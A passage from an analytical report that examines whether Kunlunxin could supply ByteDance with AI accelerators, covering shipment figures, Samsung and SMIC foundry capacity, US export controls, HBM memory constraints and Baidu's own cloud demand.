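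OpenAI is more clearly a rival to Google, but its deal is less certain. In October, The Information reported the plan in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, citing one person familiar with it, but could not learn the financial terms. Parekh writes that OpenAI itself announced the plan, which goes further than The Information's report. OpenAI would add TPUs to its Nvidia chips rather than replace them, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*. No later report appears to show a signed contract.

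Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI, much as ByteDance does with Baidu, yet Google's TPUs already run in Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). In early December, Meta was also close to a five-year lease of 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a company backed by Google's parent Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. The lease would take three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to rent out in 2027 (Faisal, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, 2026). Meta was negotiating to rent more TPUs directly from Google Cloud as well, and each deal, though not final, could be worth tens of billions of dollars (凤凰网, *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU*, 2026).

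These deals are good evidence that a large AI company wouldn't refuse a competitor's chips on principle. Anthropic's commitments and Meta's existing TPUs don't depend on the unfinished negotiations. Google's customers want its TPUs even though they know it keeps most of them, so a supplier that serves itself first can find buyers as long as it has enough left to make firm commitments.

A company such as Crux can stand between the chip designer and the customer by owning the chips and dealing with the customer itself, which limits what the designer sees. Alphabet's stake in Crux makes this separation incomplete, but a Chinese data-centre operator with no ties to Baidu could do the same for ByteDance, which already rents most of its data-centre space from other companies.

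The comparison is less helpful on trust. OpenAI and Meta can buy Nvidia's best chips if Google treats them badly, and Google knows this. ByteDance has no such fallback inside China, so it has more reason than they do to buy from a rival but is less protected if that rival lets it down. It also has less reason to want Kunlunxin's chips in particular. Google's customers are choosing TPUs even though they can buy Nvidia's chips, whereas ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin's when Nvidia's were largely unavailable to it.

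## Can Kunlunxin make enough chips for a customer of this size?

Kunlunxin probably could not have supplied ByteDance with tens of thousands of cards in 2026 without making other customers wait. Its reported orders for the year were almost three times its 2025 shipments, and it depends on other companies for the factory capacity and memory it would need to increase production. An order for 2027 looks more realistic, but only if Kunlunxin can get more of both.

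### The size of the order

The best shipment figures come from an IDC report that Reuters saw. Customers in China received about 4 million AI cards in 2025, roughly 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese makers, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* breaks down the Chinese total by maker. For scale, the last column compares each maker's shipments with an order for 50,000 cards, the number reported for Iluvatar.

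| Maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese makers' total | 50,000 cards as a share of its shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 6% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% | 19% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% | 43% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | 43% |
| All Chinese makers | 1,650,000 | 100% | 3% |

Kunlunxin would need more than five months to fill such an order at its 2025 rate, even if it supplied no other customers, whereas Huawei could fill it in a typical month.

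Kunlunxin's output has presumably grown since then, but nobody appears to have published a forecast of its 2026 shipments. Other figures give a rough range. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI accelerators in 2026, up 136%, and that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market. That leaves at most about 1.06 million for everyone else. Kunlunxin made 14% of non-Huawei cards in 2025, and the same share of 1.06 million would be about 147,000.

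(The DIGITIMES forecast should not be set against IDC's 1.65 million. A rise of 136% implies only 900,000 in 2025, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out cheaper cards.)

The banks' revenue forecasts give higher numbers, if one assumes that a card still brings in about 30,000 yuan.

| Basis | Kunlunxin cards in 2026 |
|---|---|
| DIGITIMES's forecast and Kunlunxin's 2025 share | 147,000 at most |
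| Nomura's revenue forecast of 6.6 billion yuan | 220,000 |
| JPMorgan's revenue forecast of 8.3 billion yuan | 277,000, or more if it covers only outside sales |
| Reported orders in June | 320,000 |

The orders are higher than any of the estimates. If Kunlunxin ships 220,000 cards, it will end the year 100,000 short of what customers had ordered by June, not counting any cards for ByteDance. Even if customers later cancelled some orders, ByteDance would have been asking for cards from a supplier that had apparently already sold more than it could make.

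### Who makes the chips?

Samsung made the first Kunlun chip. Baidu and Samsung announced in 2019 that it would use Samsung's 14-nanometre process. Published accounts disagree about who makes the P800.

TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists Kunlunxin among seven Chinese chip designers that rely on N+2, a process at SMIC, China's largest foundry. N+2 is roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre processes that foreign foundries introduced in 2018. TrendForce, a research firm, follows chip factories closely, but the article is mainly about Cambricon and gives no specific evidence for its claim about Kunlunxin.

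Two Chinese commentaries from July 2026 suggest that Kunlunxin has instead used a foreign foundry. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* states that Kunlunxin had mainly relied on Samsung and was moving production to SMIC, citing The Information. 伯虎财经 writes that Kunlunxin was negotiating with SMIC to move part of its production back to China, citing "several media". Both may come from the same original report, so they can't be counted as two confirmations.

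If Kunlunxin was already mass-producing the P800 at SMIC in 2025, it is odd that it was still negotiating to move there in 2026. Kunlunxin may have used both foundries, or TrendForce may have assumed that it did what most of its competitors did. SMIC is unlikely to clarify this. Almost everyone in the industry believes that it makes the main processors for AI systems. But SMIC says publicly that it makes only supporting chips, such as power management chips, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026).

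TMTPost also points to Kunlunxin's absence from the first list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable, which two Chinese agencies published in May 2026. It attributes the absence to Kunlunxin's use of Samsung, but Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, reports no reason for it. The agencies also left out Cambricon, which TrendForce believes uses the Chinese foundry SMIC, so foreign production can't explain every absence.

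No report names the M100's foundry. 伯虎财经 writes that the chip's output will depend on how much domestic capacity Kunlunxin can get, which implies a Chinese factory. The foundry is probably SMIC, an inference based on its being the only Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process in volume production. The same commentary says Kunlunxin has finished designing a fourth-generation chip, the P900, which is reportedly twice as fast as the P800, and has sent it to a factory for a first run. Once the P900 is in production, Kunlunxin would have to divide its supply of wafers among three products.

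### US limits on foundries

US rules apply even to Kunlunxin's non-American suppliers. BIS claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American equipment or software, and every leading foundry uses both.

The P800 scores 5,520, above the 4,800 limit that has applied since late 2023, and it entered mass production in 2024. Samsung would apparently have needed a licence to make it for Kunlunxin, unless it made the chips before the limit took effect or the published speed is overstated. No public report mentions a licence. This casts some doubt on the account that Samsung made the chip but doesn't rule it out, because foundries at that time relied heavily on what designers told them about a chip.

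That weakness became public in October 2024, when TechInsights found a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, and TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese designer. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, unless it comes from a designer that BIS trusts or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm the transistor count.

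A chip designer headquartered in China can't rely on being treated as trusted, so Kunlunxin's chips would have to qualify by transistor count. Kunlunxin does not appear to have published the count for its P800. Nvidia's A100, which TechInsights considers comparable in computing power, has 54 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory, so the increase would not help a chip like the P800.

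Samsung seems to have adapted to the controls before the January rule. Chiang and Wu's *Samsung pivots to mature processes in China, navigating US export controls* reported in December 2024 that the company was concentrating on older processes for Chinese customers. BIS changed its policy on finished Nvidia chips several times in 2026, but coverage of those changes mentions no relief for Chinese designers who want to use foreign foundries.

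If Samsung did make the P800, Kunlunxin may have been selling from a stock of chips built up before the rules tightened. It could then have looked well supplied for a year or two while its stock ran down. This would explain why it was talking to SMIC in 2026, though no source reports such a stock.

### The queue at SMIC

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that other foundries use to print the finest features, so it has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. TrendForce adds that SMIC has trouble importing equipment and spare parts, and that switching to Chinese tools has made its production lines less stable.

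Sources disagree about how bad the defects are. Goldman Sachs assumed in August 2026 that 23% of SMIC's advanced chips would work that year, rising to 50% in 2030, according to Huxiu. TMTPost puts the share at just over 50% in 2025. TrendForce estimates about 20% for N+3 and N+4, SMIC's newer processes, and calls N+2 the most stable of the three. Goldman's figure may therefore be an average that the newer processes pull down.

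A rough calculation shows how much of SMIC's capacity a ByteDance order would take. Suppose one wafer, the silicon disc on which a foundry prints its chips, has room for 80 P800s (an invented number, since the chip's size is not public):

80 × 23% = about 18 working chips per wafer

50,000 ÷ 18 = about 2,800 wafers

Goldman expects China's capacity for advanced wafers to grow by 46% a year, reaching 410,000 a month by 2035. Working backwards at that rate gives about 14,000 a month in 2026, so the order would take about six days of the country's output, or less with a better yield.

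SMIC could therefore make the chips easily if it chose to, but strategic customers such as Huawei already occupied most of its 7-nanometre capacity, according to a report that TrendForce relayed in June 2026. Cambricon wants to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than four times its 2025 total, and would make them with the same process. TMTPost gives exact shares of capacity for each company, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives Huawei 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month and calls this 43%, when it is 21%.

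ByteDance's money might not get Kunlunxin manufacturing capacity any sooner. Huxiu reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said SMIC allocates capacity first according to its past commitments with customers, not to newcomers who offer a higher price. If TrendForce is right, Kunlunxin is an established customer and can expect a share of any expansion, but if the Samsung account is right, it is close to being a newcomer.

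SMIC has little reason to make exceptions. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect price rises. That figure covers the whole company, including older processes, so the 7-nanometre lines could be fuller. Higher wafer prices would also raise the cost of each Kunlunxin card.

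### Memory

A finished P800 processor is useless without its high-bandwidth memory. Each card has 96 GB. If the memory came in 16 GB stacks (the actual size is not public), a ByteDance order would need:

96 ÷ 16 = 6 stacks per card

6 × 50,000 = 300,000 stacks

Neither Baidu nor Kunlunxin appears to have named the supplier. The best clue is old. Reuters reported in August 2024, from unnamed sources, that Baidu and Huawei were among the Chinese companies stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the US to restrict it. The restrictions came that December. BIS began to require a licence for HBM that carries more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. An older type called HBM2E, which moves about 460 gigabytes a second from a stack of roughly 110 square millimetres, is at twice the limit:

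460 ÷ 110 = 4.2

The rule covers South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix as well as the American company Micron, and these three make almost all of the world's HBM. Kunlunxin may therefore still be using memory that Baidu bought in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how much it has left, and the stock might not suit its newer chips.

Chinese memory makers can't yet replace it. No Chinese company makes HBM in volume, according to the page summary of *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei already ships what it calls its own HBM, but has not named the manufacturer. Huawei is also one of Kunlunxin's largest competitors, so it is unlikely to supply Kunlunxin with spare memory.

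CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had not disclosed any mass production of HBM3 when it listed its shares in July, according to Huxiu's *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (2026). By then, Samsung and SK Hynix had sent customers samples of HBM4E, which is several versions ahead. CXMT has plenty of money for development after a net profit of 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. But that profit came from ordinary memory, which is in short supply, so CXMT loses profitable sales whenever it switches a production line to HBM.

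More wafers from SMIC would not be enough without more memory. A designer with 50,000 good processors but memory for only 30,000 can sell only 30,000 cards. Memory could limit Kunlunxin's output just as easily as foundry capacity, though reports about its supply concentrate on the foundry.

### Baidu's own demand

Baidu itself wants many of the cards that Kunlunxin makes. Revenue from Baidu's GPU cloud grew 184% year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and 283% in the second, according to ServerNews, and 191% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was still 43% higher than second-quarter revenue, so the slower year-on-year growth does not mean that demand was weakening.

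These figures overstate how many new cards Baidu needs. Some of the computing runs on Nvidia chips, and Goldman Sachs linked the improvement in Baidu's cloud business to better use of its existing computing power, according to the sponsored article on 财新网. If cards stood idle in 2025 and customers rented them in 2026, revenue could rise without new chips. But Baidu can only get that gain once, and as more of its customers pay in advance, it will have to reserve cards for them.

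Selling cards to ByteDance would cost Baidu rental income. At the invented rent of 1,000 yuan a month used earlier, 50,000 cards would earn:

50,000 × 1,000 yuan × 12 months = 600 million yuan a year

That is about 150 million yuan a quarter, less than 2% of the 8.2 billion yuan that Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure brought in during the third quarter. Giving up the cards would therefore slow Baidu's cloud only a little. Selling them to ByteDance would bring in about 1.5 billion yuan at once, which gives Baidu some reason to sell because its free cash flow is negative.

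Kunlunxin may find it harder to choose between ByteDance and other outside customers. If investors in its share offering have signed the chip orders that The Information reported, they also have a claim on its output, and failing to deliver their chips during a listing would be awkward.

### Is supply about to improve?

In May, Tencent's James Mitchell forecast that Chinese chips would be plentiful in the second half of 2026. His forecast deserves some weight because a buyer as large as Tencent probably sees its suppliers' delivery plans. The DIGITIMES estimate also points to rapid growth. But shipments can more than double and still leave customers waiting if demand grows as fast.

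That seems to be what happened. In August, Dou Shen still expected supply to stay tight. According to Huxiu's October article, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was willing to pay a large premium for Huawei's cards and said that production capacity was the only obstacle. But by December, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, which suggests they expected some chips to be available.

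State media are more optimistic. The Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) points to Huawei's plan to have its Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and to a new generation of ordinary memory from CXMT. Neither gives Kunlunxin more chips. Kunlunxin could even get fewer if the new Huawei processor is popular and Huawei makes it on the production lines Kunlunxin needs.

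SMIC already uses its newer N+3 process to make a phone processor for Huawei, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges the process unsuitable for data-centre AI chips. These are much larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect. For the next year or so, growth in chip output will have to come mainly from more N+2 wafers and fewer faulty chips on each one.

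Goldman's long-term forecast looks much worse, but it covers all advanced chips, not just AI cards. Foreign foundries can still legally make many of these for Chinese customers, such as phone processors. Goldman puts the gap between China's demand for advanced wafers and its domestic supply at 92% in 2025 and still 34% in 2035. The 2025 gap leaves domestic supply meeting only 8% of demand, but Chinese makers supplied 41% of the AI cards sold in China that year.

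A firm order from ByteDance could help Kunlunxin get more capacity at SMIC. If SMIC rewards customers who commit early, Kunlunxin could promise to buy more wafers with a large prepaid order than it could by guessing at its sales. ByteDance has the cash to prepay, but it would have to do so many months before it received any cards, and the money would be at risk if SMIC gave the capacity to Huawei or if Kunlunxin could not get the memory it needed.
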